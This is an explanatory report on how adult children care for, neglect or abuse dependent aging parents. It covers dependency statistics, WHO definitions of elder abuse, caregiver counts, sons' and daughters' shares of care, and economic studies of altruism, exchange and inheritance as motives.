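# How adult children care for or neglect dependent aging parents

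## What it means for parents to depend on their grown children

Parents begin with nearly complete power over their children. They feed, wash and house them, control the money and make the decisions. Late in life this often changes, and parents come to need their children's help, which is called the reversal of dependency. The help may be a weekly lift to the shops, or a daughter may dress and feed her mother, pay the bills from her mother's account and choose where her mother will live. Most of what children do in this position is unpaid care, the help that relatives and friends give without a wage. Some children give no care, and some use their position to harm the parent.

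Longer lives have made it common for parents to depend on their grown children. In 2022, 57.8 million people in the United States, 17.3 percent of the population, were 65 or over, according to *Older Americans 2024*, a compilation of data from sixteen federal agencies (Federal Interagency Forum on Aging-Related Statistics, 2024). At that year's death rates, an American who reaches 65 can expect to live another 18.9 years, and one who reaches 85 another 6.4. A husband or wife is often the first person to help, but many people outlive their spouses. Nearly two-thirds of Americans aged 65 to 74 are married, but at 85 and over fewer than a third are, and just over half are widowed. Parents therefore tend to need the most help at an age when a son or daughter may be their closest living relative.

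### Measuring dependence

Researchers usually measure dependence by asking whether a person can do the activities of daily living, which are basic self-care tasks. Interviewers for a large American survey of people on Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, ask about six: bathing, dressing, eating, walking, getting in and out of chairs, and using the toilet. They also ask about the instrumental activities of daily living, which a person needs to do to run a household: using the telephone, light housework, heavy housework, preparing meals, shopping and managing money. Anyone who has difficulty with a task, or cannot do it for a health reason, counts as having a limitation.

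On that measure, 37 percent of Medicare beneficiaries aged 65 and over had a limitation or lived in a long-term care facility in 2021. Twelve percent had trouble with instrumental tasks alone, 23 percent had trouble with at least one basic activity, and 3 percent were in a facility. The share rose with age, from 30 percent among people aged 65 to 74 to 40 percent among those aged 75 to 84 and 65 percent among those 85 and over. It was also higher among women (42 percent) than men (31 percent). The overall share was 47 percent in 1992, so an American of a given age is probably less likely to be dependent now than a generation ago.

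Many people who have difficulty with a task can manage it without another person's help. Among Medicare beneficiaries who lived outside institutions and had trouble with a basic activity, 42 percent used equipment alone, such as a walking frame or a rail in the bath, and 35 percent had help from another person, with or without equipment. Surveys that count only people who need help therefore produce much smaller numbers. The trade publication McKnight's Senior Living reported results for the first half of 2018 from a different American survey, which counted only people who needed help with personal care.

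| What counts | Ages 65–74 | Ages 75–84 | 85 and over | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty with any basic or instrumental activity, or life in a long-term care facility (2021) | 30% | 40% | 65% | Federal Interagency Forum on Aging-Related Statistics |
| A lot of difficulty with, or inability in, at least one of six functions, such as walking, seeing or remembering (2022) | 13.2% | 22.0% | 39.4% | Federal Interagency Forum on Aging-Related Statistics |
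| Need for another person's help with personal care (early 2018) | 3.7% | 8.7% | 19.6% | McKnight's Senior Living |

The second and third rows leave out people in nursing homes, who are the most dependent, so both understate need among the very old. But the gap between the top and bottom rows comes mostly from different definitions. Two-thirds of people past 85 find some part of daily life hard, while about one in five of those still living at home needs hands-on help with washing, dressing or eating.

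The English figures follow the same pattern. In the 2024 interviews behind the Health Survey for England's *Social care for older adults*, 75 percent of people aged 65 to 69 needed no help with any of thirteen activities, compared with 49 percent of those aged 80 and over. The survey counts people who manage alone with difficulty as needing help. This is why 24 percent of those over 65 had a need with some basic activity for which they had received no help in the past month, while only 13 percent had received help with any basic activity. Many of the 24 percent were coping, slowly and with effort. For shopping, housework and paperwork, interviewers told people to leave out help they got only because of how their household divides its chores, so a husband who has never done the laundry does not count as needing help with it. After adjustment for age, 37 percent of people in the poorest third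 of households needed help with a basic activity, compared with 14 percent in the richest third.

A researcher can also use the two lists to see what access a helper gets. A parent who cannot bathe alone needs someone in the bathroom, usually out of sight of everyone else. If the parent only needs help with bills, the helper needs the bank card and password but may live two hundred miles away.

### Four kinds of power

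A grown child can have power over a parent through greater physical strength, mental capacity, money or legal authority, but a child with one of these advantages may not have the others.

In most families, the balance of physical strength shifts first. A son of eighteen can usually lift more than his mother can, but this doesn't matter until decades later, when she cannot get out of a chair unaided and so cannot reach a telephone or leave a room where somebody is shouting at her. Disability is much more common in the parents' generation, but some of their children are disabled too. In 2024, 32.6 percent of Americans aged 80 and over had a lot of difficulty with, or could not manage, at least one of the six functions in the table above, according to the Washington Group on Disability Statistics' *Disability in the United States* (2025). The figure was 9 percent for people in their fifties,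 the age of many of their children, and 12.2 percent for people in their sixties, so a parent of 92 may well depend on a daughter of 66 with a bad back.

Mental capacity is the ability to understand a decision, weigh it and communicate a choice. English doctors and judges assess it separately for each decision, so a man may be able to choose what to eat and whom to see but unable to judge a contract for the sale of his house. Dementia is the most common cause of losing capacity in old age. Among Americans aged 65 and over living outside nursing homes, 5.9 percent had dementia in 2022, down from 8.4 percent in 2011. Among those 85 and over, the rates were 20.7 percent for women and 17.6 percent for men. All these rates would be higher if nursing home residents were included. Still, most very old parents living outside nursing homes can understand what their children are doing and object to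 it.

Dependent parents can still have financial power, and many own more than the children who look after them. In 2022, the median American household headed by someone aged 65 or over had a net worth of $406,750, about double the 1989 figure after inflation, and the poverty rate among older people (10.2 percent) was statistically indistinguishable from the rate among working-age adults (10.6 percent). However, the median for older households headed by non-White or Hispanic people was $167,930, and poverty was more common at 85 and over than at 65 to 74. A parent who can no longer manage her money depends on others to do so however much she has, and the more she has, the more a dishonest helper can take. A poor parent is vulnerable in another way, because she cannot pay someone else to help if her son will not.

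Legal authority is the only one of the four that someone has to grant. In English and American law, being a person's son or daughter gives no general right to run their finances or decide where they live. A parent can grant this right through a power of attorney, a document that authorises someone else to act for them and is often written to last after they lose mental capacity. The parent chooses the child and can cancel the document while they still have capacity. A court can also give a child this right through guardianship, called conservatorship in some places, which transfers the power to make a person's decisions to someone else. A judge may appoint a guardian even if the parent objects.

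An invented family shows how many years can separate these changes. Irene is a widow of 72 who owns her house and has just lent her son Paul the money for a car. Paul, who is 45, is strong enough to carry her upstairs, but that makes no difference to either of them. At 79 she breaks a hip, and he helps her in and out of the bath for two months until she can wash alone again. At 81 she signs a power of attorney so that he can pay her bills when she is in hospital. She reads the bank statements every month, and he knows she does. By 85 her memory is failing and she no longer opens the statements. The power of attorney is the same, but nobody now checks how Paul uses it, and Irene could no longer cancel it. She remains the richer of the two until 88, when she moves into a care home and the fees begin to use up the money from the sale of her house. Only then, sixteen years after the loan, is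 Paul ahead of her in every respect.

Other families reach this point in a different order, and many never reach it. A stroke can take away a parent's strength and capacity to make decisions in an afternoon. Another parent may die at 90 having lost only the ability to climb stairs. Children grow up at a roughly known rate, and a parent's legal authority over them ends on a fixed birthday, but there is no set age at which grown children gain authority over a parent. Families therefore have to work out for themselves who decides what, sometimes over a period of years.

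### What counts as elder abuse

The World Health Organization's *Abuse of older people* (2024) gives the standard definition of elder abuse, which is "a single or repeated act, or lack of appropriate action", within any relationship that carries "an expectation of trust", which "causes harm or distress to an older person". The definition covers single incidents, failures to act, and distress without injury.

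WHO recognises physical, sexual, psychological or emotional, and financial or material abuse of older people, as well as neglect, abandonment and serious loss of dignity or respect. A son commits physical abuse if he grips his father's arm hard enough to bruise it because the old man is slow getting to the car. A relative who touches a woman sexually without her consent while helping her wash commits sexual abuse. A daughter who threatens her mother with a nursing home every time her mother asks for something may be committing psychological or emotional abuse. A son who pays his own rent with his mother's bank card commits financial or material abuse. A man who leaves his father at a hospital and stops answering the phone has abandoned him. Neglect is the failure of a person responsible for an older person's care to meet that person's basic needs, as when a daughter who has taken on her mother's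 care leaves her in soiled clothes for a day. A carer who changes an old man's incontinence pad in front of visitors takes away his dignity, even if nothing else is wrong with the care.

The definition has two problems, one of which is how it treats intention. The 2024 wording does not mention intention, but a second WHO page, also titled *Abuse of older people*, refers to "an intentional act, or failure to act". *The Toronto Declaration for the Prevention of Elder Abuse*, from the Canadian Network for the Prevention of Elder Abuse, reproduces the older text behind the standard definition, which includes neglect that is "intentional or unintentional". If an exhausted daughter twice forgets her father's heart tablets, her lapse can be neglect under the Toronto text, but it is hard to see how it could be under the second WHO page. The broader wording better describes what happens to parents,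 since a missed tablet does the same damage whatever the reason. It is a poor guide to blame, and a count that uses it will combine deliberate cruelty with lapses caused by tiredness.

The other is trust. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, available on openparliament.ca, Marie Beaulieu traced the definition back to the 2002 declaration and pointed out that the trust requirement excludes harm between strangers. The definition therefore covers a son who takes his widowed mother's savings but not a telephone swindler who does the same. That boundary suits a study of families, but the phrase "appropriate action" is harder to apply because people disagree about what a grown child owes. A son who moves abroad and telephones twice a year has perhaps let his mother down, but few people would call it neglect unless he had taken on responsibility for her care.

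### Children, spouses and paid carers

This report is about adult children and their parents, and it discusses spouses and paid carers only for comparison. A husband who looks after his wife is usually near her in age, his own health may be failing, and neither of them raised the other. A paid carer has a wage, an employer and the option of resigning, and can do the job well without any shared past. WHO's definition of elder abuse covers every relationship of trust, so its estimate that about one in six people aged 60 and over suffers some abuse in the community in a year includes abuse by husbands, wives and others as well as by sons and daughters.

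Aging parents' dependence on their children is also relevant to artificial intelligence. Some people who think about AI expect it to become more powerful than the people who build and train it, and aging parents are a common example of a weaker party that raised the stronger one. Whether the two cases are alike in other ways is debatable.

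## How much care adult children give, and which of them give it

Estimates of how many Americans look after a relative or friend differ by tens of millions. AARP, a membership organisation for people over 50, and the National Alliance for Caregiving, an advocacy group, put the number at 63 million in 2025, or nearly one adult in four. Jennifer Wolff of Johns Hopkins University and two colleagues put it at 24.1 million in 2022. The two teams defined care differently, and both counted spouses and friends as well as sons and daughters.

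### Two ways to count carers

The figure of 63 million carers is based on carers' own accounts. According to AARP's *New Report Reveals Crisis Point for America’s 63 million Family Caregivers*, researchers surveyed 6,858 carers through an online panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by random sampling. Slides for the National Alliance for Caregiving's *Caregiving in the US 2025* (2025) show that the opening question about care for adults asked whether anyone in the household had provided unpaid care to a relative or friend aged 18 or over in the last twelve months. The examples of care included managing money, arranging services and visiting regularly. The designers chose a whole year to include short spells of care, such as help during cancer treatment. A son who drove his mother to hospital for only six weeks of that year could therefore count.

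Many of the carers in this total do not look after an old person. Four million care for a child with an illness or disability, and the other 59 million care for an adult. In a companion report, AARP put the number caring for someone aged 50 or over at 51 million. The blogger Howard Gleckman, in *Who Are Family Caregivers Of Seniors And People With Disabilities?*, gives about 41 million for people aged 65 and over. According to AARP, about 11 million of the 59 million receive some money for the care, often through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and the other 47.8 million receive none.

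*The Number Of Family Caregivers Helping Older US Adults Increased* (Wolff, Cornman and Freedman, 2025) identifies caregivers through the older people they help. It uses the National Health and Aging Trends Study, which interviews a random sample of people on Medicare aged 65 and over. Each person names the relatives and friends who gave them unpaid help in the past month (*Caregivers serving as confidants*). Help with shopping, cooking and other chores counts only if the person needed it because of their health or functioning (*The Future Availability of Family Caregivers*). A linked survey then contacts up to five of the helpers, and about 60 percent take part, according to the blog Healthcare Economist's *Number of US caregivers increases from 18 to 24 million* (2025). The count excludes people who help residents of skilled nursing facilities.

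If Gleckman's figure is right, age explains 22 million of the 39 million difference between the two totals. The other 17 million must come from the longer period, the looser definition of care and the choice of whom to ask. A father may not mention, or even know about, the hour his daughter spends each week arguing with his insurer, but she is likely to report it.

A third survey helps to separate these reasons. *Family Caregiving in an Aging America* (Parker, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 8,750 adults in September 2025. Ten percent considered themselves a caregiver for a parent aged 65 or over. That is more than 25 million people, which exceeds Wolff's total for carers of every kind. Pew asked about the present, so the twelve-month period cannot be the main reason why surveys of carers produce high numbers. Some people who call themselves carers do very little, since only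 68 percent of Pew's group regularly helped with errands, health care, money or personal care, but that is still about 17 million people. Wolff's count is the safer guide to regular help with a health problem, though it probably misses a good deal of organising and paperwork.

### What children contribute

Forty percent of carers in the AARP survey look after a parent, as do 40.7 percent of those in Wolff's count. The AARP total is much larger, so its share represents about 25 million people, while Wolff's represents just under 10 million.

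| Source | Who answered | All carers | Children caring for a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Alliance for Caregiving and AARP (2025) | Carers, about the last 12 months | 63 million | About 25 million (40%) |
| Wolff and colleagues (2022) | People aged 65 and over, about the last month; then their helpers | 24.1 million | About 9.8 million (40.7%) |
| Parker (2025 survey) | Adults who consider themselves carers for a parent or partner aged 65 or over | About 13% of adults | 10% of adults, or more than 25 million |

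Children are still the largest group of helpers in Wolff's data, though their share has fallen since 2011. According to PRB's *Fact Sheet*, a population research organisation's summary of the study, children make up 49.1 percent of carers for people with dementia and 38.4 percent of carers for people without it. Spouses make up a smaller share of carers for people with dementia (17.7 percent) than for people without it (24.5 percent), probably because many people are already widowed at the ages when dementia is most common.

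Family carers in Wolff's study gave an average of 17 hours a week in 2022. Those helping someone with dementia gave 31.0 hours, up from 21.4 in 2011, while the others gave 13.9, down from 15.3. The AARP average for carers of people over 50 is higher, at 26 hours, and 23 percent of these carers give 40 hours or more, according to the John A. Hartford Foundation's *NAC and AARP Report*. All these averages include spouses, who usually live with the person they look after, so the average for sons and daughters is probably lower.

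Children mostly help with errands and administration. Among people Pew surveyed who cared for a parent, 52 percent regularly helped with errands, housework or repairs, 42 percent with managing health care and 39 percent with managing money. Only 16 percent regularly helped with personal care such as bathing or dressing, and another 15 percent did so occasionally.

Children are more likely to become carers as the parent ages. Pew found that 16 percent of adults with a parent aged 65 to 74 considered themselves that parent's carer, compared with 31 percent of those with a parent of 75 or over. Caring is also more common among people on lower incomes. Among adults with an older parent, spouse or partner, 39 percent of those on lower incomes were carers, compared with 23 percent on middle incomes and 16 percent on upper incomes. Poorer people tend to have poorer parents, who are more often disabled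 (more than twice as often in the English figures) and less able to pay for help. Caring may also lower income, because a daughter who cuts her hours to look after her father earns less.

### Sons, daughters and their siblings

Women make up 61 percent of carers in the AARP survey and 62.5 percent in Wolff's. These figures cover all carers, and the gap between sons and daughters in time spent on care is wider. In 2014 the sociologist Angelina Grigoryeva reported that daughters gave their parents an average of 12.3 hours of care a month and sons 5.6. She used the 2004 wave of the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews more than 26,000 Americans over 50 every two years. Both averages are far below Wolff's 17 hours a week, most likely because Grigoryeva included the many sons and daughters who gave no care, whereas Wolff's figure covers only people who were already helping.

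Grigoryeva also concluded that sons give relatively less care if they have a sister and daughters give relatively more if they have a brother, according to *Daughters Provide as Much Elderly Parent Care as They Can*, the American Sociological Association's press release for her conference paper. She took this as a sign that sons pass the work to their sisters.

A son's smaller share of care when he has a sister does not prove that he cuts his hours. Suppose that every daughter gave 12 hours a month and every son 6, whatever siblings they had. A son with one brother would provide half of the care their parents got from their children, and a son with one sister would provide a third. Better evidence that sons leave care to others is Grigoryeva's finding that sons' caregiving was associated only with whether someone else, such as a sister or the parent's spouse, could do it. Daughters' caregiving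 was associated with their jobs and their own children. Even this is a correlation, and families in which a son has no sister may differ in other ways.

The figures of 12.3 and 5.6 hours are best treated as a rough ratio of two to one, because they describe only 2004 and come from a working paper. The association warned that papers at its meeting have typically not yet appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Grigoryeva published her article three years later in the *American Sociological Review* as *Own Gender, Sibling's Gender, Parent's Gender* (2017). It used interviews from 1995 and 2010 about parents aged 70 to 85 who had several children, according to Contexts' *How Grown Siblings Divide Care Work*. She again found that daughters gave more care than sons, that sons did relatively less if they had sisters, and that the pattern did not change over time. She also found that sons did relatively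 more for fathers and daughters relatively more for mothers, which adds to daughters' load because women live longer and are more often disabled in old age.

More recent sources count carers instead of hours, and they also find more caregiving among women. Using data from 2015, *The Enduring Strength of Biology and Gender* (Patterson, Schoeni and colleagues, 2020) found that biological daughters were the most likely to help a parent who needed it, followed by biological sons, stepdaughters and stepsons. The order held after adjustment for other characteristics of the child and the parent, so being a biological child mattered more than being a woman. In 2025, 28 percent of women with an older parent, spouse or partner told Pew that they were carers, compared with 23 percent of men. This gap is much narrower than the one in hours, so it seems that sons are nearly as likely as daughters to help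 a parent but spend less time on it.

### When the state provides more

The United States leaves much of this work to families, while other countries pay for more of it from taxes. Comparisons between countries often use the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE), which interviews people aged 50 and over, and they have found a difference between northern and southern Europe. In Denmark and Sweden, where local authorities provide home help, many grown children help their parents, but usually with a few hours of shopping, repairs or forms. In Italy and Spain, a smaller share of children help, but those who do give far more time and more personal care. The usual explanation is that public carers in the north do the washing and dressing, which leaves children free to do lighter jobs.

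Children divide care unequally even where public care is available. *Will your child take care of you in your old age?* used a 2011 Swedish survey of 931 people aged 76 and over, 86.2 percent of those approached. Among parents receiving care, it examined how much each child gave and whether this varied with the child's gender and social class. The paper calls the result "unequal caregiving". The reports came from the parents, or from a relative or health worker if the parent was too ill, so the children had less opportunity to exaggerate their own part.

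### Parents who get no help from their children

Three-quarters of American adults with a parent aged 65 or over do not consider themselves that parent's carer. Most of them are not neglecting their parent, because most parents of that age can look after themselves. Data on older people are a better guide to how many go without care. According to *QuickStats* (2023), which uses an American government health survey from 2021, 13.8 percent of people aged 65 to 74 received care at home from a friend or relative in the previous twelve months, as did 19.4 percent of those aged 75 to 84 and 39.8 percent of those aged 85 and over. In each age group, this share is within three percentage points of the share who had serious difficulty with at least one function a year later. Friends and relatives seem to care for about as many people as have serious limitations, though the figures cannot show whether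 they are the same people.

Wolff's data allow a rough estimate of how many older people receive family care but none from a child. Each recipient had about two carers, so the 24.1 million carers were helping about 12 million people. Fewer than 10 million of the carers were adult children. If each child helped one parent and no parent had two children helping, about 2 million people, or one in six, would have had help only from a spouse, friend or other relative. Siblings who share the care of a parent make the real number higher, while children who look after both parents make it lower. Some of the 2 million have no living children, and the estimate leaves out parents with no family help at all.

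A parent with no help from children may be well looked after by a paid aide, and one with attentive daughters may still go without care, so the National Health and Aging Trends Study measures unmet need by its consequences. Interviewers ask whether, for lack of help, a person has had to stay in bed, gone without washing or a hot meal, or wet or soiled their clothes. *Associations between Caregiver-Provider Communication Quality and Unmet Care Needs Among Older Adults* adds up twelve such consequences, including unpaid bills and mistakes with medicines. By this measure, an old man whose daughter comes every evening after work has an unmet need if he sits in wet clothes from two o'clock until six.

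This test is stricter than the English one, so the 24 percent with an unmet need in England is an upper limit on the share who were going without help with something they could not do themselves. The English figure also covers people both with and without children.

### What caring costs the carer

Of the people who regularly helped a parent, 56 percent told Pew that it had improved the relationship and 16 percent that it had harmed it. In other parts of their lives, more of them reported harm than benefit. This was true of emotional well-being (39 percent against 28), physical health (33 against 19), money (32 against 18) and social life (36 against 15). Women were more likely than men to report harm to their emotional well-being (47 percent against 30) and their physical health (38 against 26).

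In the AARP survey, 70 percent of carers aged 18 to 64 had a job, and 58 percent of working carers had gone in late, left early or taken time off to provide care. *Trends in Caregiving, Work, and Caregiving-Related Work Consequences* (Patterson, Freedman and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of working carers of older adults at 9.6 million in 2023, up from 7.8 million in 2011. More than 70 percent were women in both years. Over the same period, the share of working male carers who were distracted at work by caring rose from 3.0 to 7.1 percent, close to the 9.1 percent among women. Other carers stop working or never start. Only 34.6 percent of people who looked after someone with dementia had a job in 2022, down from 42.5 percent in 2011.

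Carers also spend their own money, about $7,200 a year on average by AARP's estimate. Nearly half of the carers in the AARP survey reported some financial harm, and 23 percent had taken on more debt. Only 6 to 13 percent of the carers in Wolff's survey said caring caused them financial, physical or emotional difficulty, whereas 64 percent of AARP's reported moderate or high emotional stress. AARP's figure includes people with only moderate stress, and its sample includes people who look after disabled children and younger adults. Neither survey shows what carers' health and finances would have been if they had not taken on the role. Since poorer people are more likely to become carers, some of the debt and ill health was probably there before the parent needed help.

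## Why adult children care: affection, exchange and example

Daughters give their parents about twice as many hours of care as sons do, and people on low incomes are more likely to be carers than people on high ones. Neither pattern explains why children provide care. Economists have three main explanations. A daughter may look after her father because his welfare matters to her (altruism), because he gives her something in return (exchange), or because she wants her own children to follow her example and care for her one day (the demonstration effect). All three could be true of the same daughter, but they lead to different predictions about care when a family's circumstances change, especially when the parent runs out of money.

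### Caring about the parent's welfare

In economics, altruism means that one person's utility, or wellbeing as that person judges it, rises with another's. Suppose a daughter has T hours a week to divide between paid work at an hourly wage w and care for her father. She gives h hours of care and lives on what she earns in the rest. Her brothers, friends of the family and paid aides together give her father H hours, and N stands for how much help he needs. She chooses h to make this sum as large as possible:

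u(w(T − h)) + β × v(h + H, N)

Here u is the value she gets from her own spending, v is her father's welfare, and β is the weight she puts on his welfare. At her best choice, the following condition holds:

w × u′(w(T − h)) = β × v′(h + H, N)

The left side is what she loses by giving another hour of care, which is the wage she gives up multiplied by the value to her of one more dollar. The right side is what her father gains from that hour, multiplied by how much she cares about him. If the right side were larger, she would do better by giving more time. If her loss from even the first hour is greater than the right side, she gives none, so a child can care about a parent and still not help.

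The daughter gives more care when her father's need rises, because an extra hour then does him more good, and less when other people do more for him, because an extra hour then does him less good. This fits Grigoryeva's finding that sons tended to give less care when someone else, such as a sister, could provide it. The effect of wages is less certain. A raise means each hour of care costs the daughter more in lost pay, but it also makes her richer, so losing a dollar matters less to her. Economists usually expect better-paid children to give less care, which follows only if the first effect outweighs the second.

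### Caring for a return

In the exchange account, children provide care in return for something from the parent, such as cash, a rent-free room, help with the grandchildren or an inheritance. *The Strategic Bequest Motive* (Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers, 1985) sets out the inheritance version. A parent keeps wealth in a form that can pass to heirs, such as a house or savings, and makes each child's share depend on how that child behaves. Economists call this a strategic bequest. A parent who gives the money away early, or spends it on an annuity (a contract that pays an income for life and then ends), can no longer use it to influence the children.

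The threat to withhold an inheritance must also be believable, which requires at least two possible heirs. A widow with one son can threaten to leave her house to a charity unless he visits, but if he knows that she would much rather he had it, he can ignore the threat. If she also has a daughter and would be content for either child to have the house, she can threaten to leave it to the other, and both have reason to take her seriously. The second heir could also be a niece or a charity, provided that the parent really would be willing to leave the estate there.

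If the model is right, children should be more attentive to parents with more wealth to bequeath, but a larger pension that ends at death should make no difference. Wealth should also have no effect on attention in families with one child and no other plausible heir. The model's weak point is that a parent can rewrite a will after receiving care, so the children must believe that the parent will keep the bargain.

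### Setting an example

Parents cannot make an enforceable contract with their young children for care in old age. Cox and Stark, in *Intergenerational Transfers and the Demonstration Effect*, suggested that parents instead teach by example, because children see how their parents treat their grandparents and later behave the same way. Adults who want to be looked after therefore have a reason to help their own parents while their children can see it.

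If this is right, people with young children at home should help their parents more than similar people without them. They should also favour help that their children can notice, such as a family visit, over a bank transfer, which probably doesn't set an example. The help should decline after the children leave home, and people who never had children would need some other motive.

### A parent who loses everything

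In a hypothetical example, Claire could earn $20 an hour after tax, and a dollar is worth the same to her whatever her income. Her father owns a house and pays an aide for four hours a week. Claire gives him six hours a week, and her brother, the only other possible heir, gives none. Affection, exchange and example can each explain Claire's six hours.

- Altruism: the value Claire puts on her father's gain from another hour is $200 divided by the total hours of help he gets. This falls to $20, the cost of her time, at ten hours. The aide provides four of them, so she provides six.
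- Exchange: her father will leave her an equal share of the estate only if she gives six hours a week. She reckons this is worth $120 a week to her, which just covers her time.
- Demonstration: the value of another hour, in better treatment from her own son later on, is $120 divided by the hours he sees her give. This falls to $20 at six hours.

Now suppose her father's business fails, and he loses the house, his savings and the aide. The table shows what Claire does in this case and in two others.

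| Claire's motive | At the start | Her father loses everything | Her son leaves home | Her brother dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 6 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Exchange for an inheritance | 6 hours | 0 hours | 6 hours | 0 hours |
| Demonstration | 6 hours | 6 hours | 0 hours | 6 hours |

If Claire helps her father out of altruism, she takes over from the aide when he loses his money. If she helps in exchange for something, she has less reason to help, because he has nothing left to pay her with. The same would be true after her brother's death, because her father would still have the house but could no longer threaten to leave it to someone else. Real motives are mixed, which complicates any test. If Claire were moved partly by affection and partly by the house, the two effects might cancel out when her father lost his money, and a researcher who saw no change in her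 help might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

### Do richer parents get more attention?

Bernheim and his colleagues used an American survey of people around retirement age to compare the wealth parents could bequeath with how often their grown children visited and telephoned. Parents with more to leave got more attention, and the researchers concluded that parents often use bequests to pay for services.

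The link between wealth and attention did not hold up when Perozek (1998), in *A Reexamination of the Strategic Bequest Motive*, took fuller account of the characteristics of children and families. Telephone calls are also very different from physical care, such as help with washing. Sloan, Picone and Hoerger (1997), in *The Supply of Children's Time to Disabled Elderly Parents*, used the National Long-Term Care Survey to study care for disabled parents directly. They tested a model in which relatives behave strategically and found that the evidence did not generally support a strategic bequest motive.

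A parent's need seems to matter more than their wealth. In *The Provision of Time to the Elderly by Their Children*, Boersch-Supan, Gokhale and colleagues matched data on older people with data on their children. They found that parents received more time if they were older, in worse health or living outside an institution. Daughters gave more time than sons, and healthier and younger children gave more than others. The parent's wealth was not among the main influences they listed.

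Twins allow a closer test, because they have the same parents. *Parental Allocations to Children* (Behrman and Rosenzweig, 2002) uses survey answers from 3,682 same-sex twins born in Minnesota between 1936 and 1955. If siblings compete for an inheritance, one twin's visits should depend partly on the other twin's situation. For example, a twin should have less reason to visit if the other lives far from the parents. But the other twin's distance from the parents, schooling, earnings, marital status and number of children had no detectable effect on visits, even when considered together.

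Other results from the twins fit altruism quite well. People whose father or mother had died spent about 13 more days a year with the surviving parent than people with both parents alive spent with theirs. Each additional child in the family was associated with about five fewer days of visits per child, as expected if siblings stand in for each other. People visited about four fewer days for every hundred miles between their home and their parents'. But an altruistic twin should visit more if the other twin lives far away and can do little, and there was no sign of this either. The figures count days with some contact, so a day that included lunch with a healthy mother counts as much as a day spent nursing her.

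### How parents divide their estates

Most parents divide their estates equally, whereas a parent who used a will to pay for care would be expected to leave more to the child who gave it. Behrman and Rosenzweig recount that when Nigel Tomes asked heirs in Cleveland what they and their siblings had received about five years earlier, fewer than half of the siblings reported equal amounts. Paul Menchik then checked the wills themselves, for the same city and period, and found equal division in about 80 percent of families, so the heirs seem to have misremembered what they got.

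The twins made similar mistakes. Among those whose parents had both died, 92.1 percent said their twin had inherited the same amount. Yet when Behrman and Rosenzweig compared what each twin reported for their own inheritance, the average gap within pairs was more than $9,000. Because each twin had reported both inheritances, the economists could separate reporting errors from real differences. They estimated that real differences between twins accounted for only 0.6 percent of the variation. The twins therefore inherited nearly the same amounts, although they did not visit their parents equally.

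Equal wills are weaker evidence against the strategic model than they seem. If a threat of disinheritance works perfectly, every child behaves well, so the parent never carries it out and leaves equal shares. Behrman and Rosenzweig reply that siblings should then also visit equally, and the twins they studied did not. A defender of the model could say that a sensible mother asks less of a child who lives farther away. But if the model allows for both unequal visits and equal wills, it becomes very hard to refute.

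*Of Love and Other Motives* (Alessie, Angelini and Suari-Andreu, 2026) is the largest test, using Dutch tax data on 589,693 estates left to 1,582,735 children between 2007 and 2021. Parents, or the default inheritance rules, divided 71.73 percent of these estates exactly equally. Dutch law lets each child claim half of an equal share, so a mother with two children must leave each at least a quarter of her estate, but she can still leave one three times as much as the other.

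The records do not show who gave care, so Alessie and colleagues used two signs of it, being a daughter and living near the parent. They confirmed with Dutch survey data that daughters and children who live nearby tend to give more care. Within the same family, daughters were 0.2 percent more likely than sons to inherit, and children in the parent's neighbourhood were about 3 percent more likely than those in another municipality. Among children who did inherit, sons and daughters received practically the same amount. The economists found no significant difference between sudden and expected deaths, although an expected death gives a parent time to change a will in favour of a helpful child.

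American parents have more freedom to divide their estates unequally, and more of them do so. Over a third of those with wills plan to, according to work by Francesconi, Pollak and Tabasso that the Dutch economists cite. These plans are most common in families with stepchildren or weak relationships between parent and child. A mother who leaves less to a son who never calls may be punishing him, or may feel less for him. In some American data on estates and life insurance, children who give care also receive larger shares, so a minority of families probably do exchange care for inheritance.

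*Inter Vivos Transfers and Exchange*, an economics article on lifetime gifts, notes that parents usually divide their estates equally and their lifetime gifts unequally, while care falls mostly on some of the children. Parents may be paying their carers while they are alive and keeping the will equal to avoid a quarrel. In the Dutch data, only 23.43 percent of families divided gifts equally over the period. But the extra money went to children who had less wealth than their siblings, which suggests altruism, and there was no consistent evidence that parents were paying for care.

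### Using income to tell the motives apart

Researchers can also test for exchange without observing any services. Cox (1987), in *Motives for Private Income Transfers*, looked at how the amount of money passed between living people changes with the recipient's income. An altruistic giver gives less to someone who is better off, because that person needs it less. If the money is payment for services, the amount could rise or fall. Suppose a mother pays her son $100 for ten hours of help, at $10 an hour. He gets a better job and now wants $20 an hour. If she cuts back to six hours, she pays him $120, so he gets more from her even though he is richer, which cannot happen under simple altruism. If she cuts back to four hours, she pays him $80, which fits both accounts. Only a positive link between income and the amount received can therefore distinguish exchange from altruism.

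Cox found that American transfers fitted exchange better than altruism. Cox and Jimenez later applied the same reasoning and found the opposite. Cox et al. (2004) suggest how both could be right. They found that private transfers rise as the recipient's income falls, but only among low-income households. A sample with few poor recipients would therefore contain little sign of altruism.

The strictest test of altruism concerns money that parents give to children. If one dollar were taken from a child and given to the parents, the family's total income would be unchanged, so parents who had already chosen the division they liked best should give the dollar back. Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff (1997), in *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers*, estimated that parents would give back less than 13 cents. Even people who are fond of a relative evidently do not treat that relative's money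 as interchangeable with their own. This rejects an exact version of altruism, in which the giver cares only about how much each person ends up with. It does not show that parents are indifferent to their children, or that a daughter spends time with her father in return for money. Most of these tests concern money, much of it given by the old to the young.

### Help given long before

Children may also care for their parents in return for what their parents did for them decades earlier. Unlike a strategic bequest, this exchange doesn't depend on the parent's remaining wealth, because the parent has already done their part. A parent who loses all their money at 80 still has a claim to the child's help.

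Silverstein, Conroy and colleagues (2002), in *Reciprocity in Parent–Child Relations Over the Adult Life Course*, examined whether children repay their parents' early help, using six waves of a long-running University of Southern California study. They measured the affection, time and money that parents gave their teenage and young adult children, then tracked how much support those children gave in middle age. They compared three possibilities. If early help works like an investment, children who received more should give more back whether or not the parent is in difficulty. If it works like insurance, the extra support should appear only when the parent becomes frail or very old. If children act from altruism or another motive unrelated to repayment, early help should make no difference.

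Parents who had spent more time with their children, or had given them more money, tended to receive more support later. This is evidence for reciprocity, but reciprocity is difficult to separate from affection. A daughter whose father spent his weekends with her when she was fifteen probably enjoys his company as well as feeling obliged to him.

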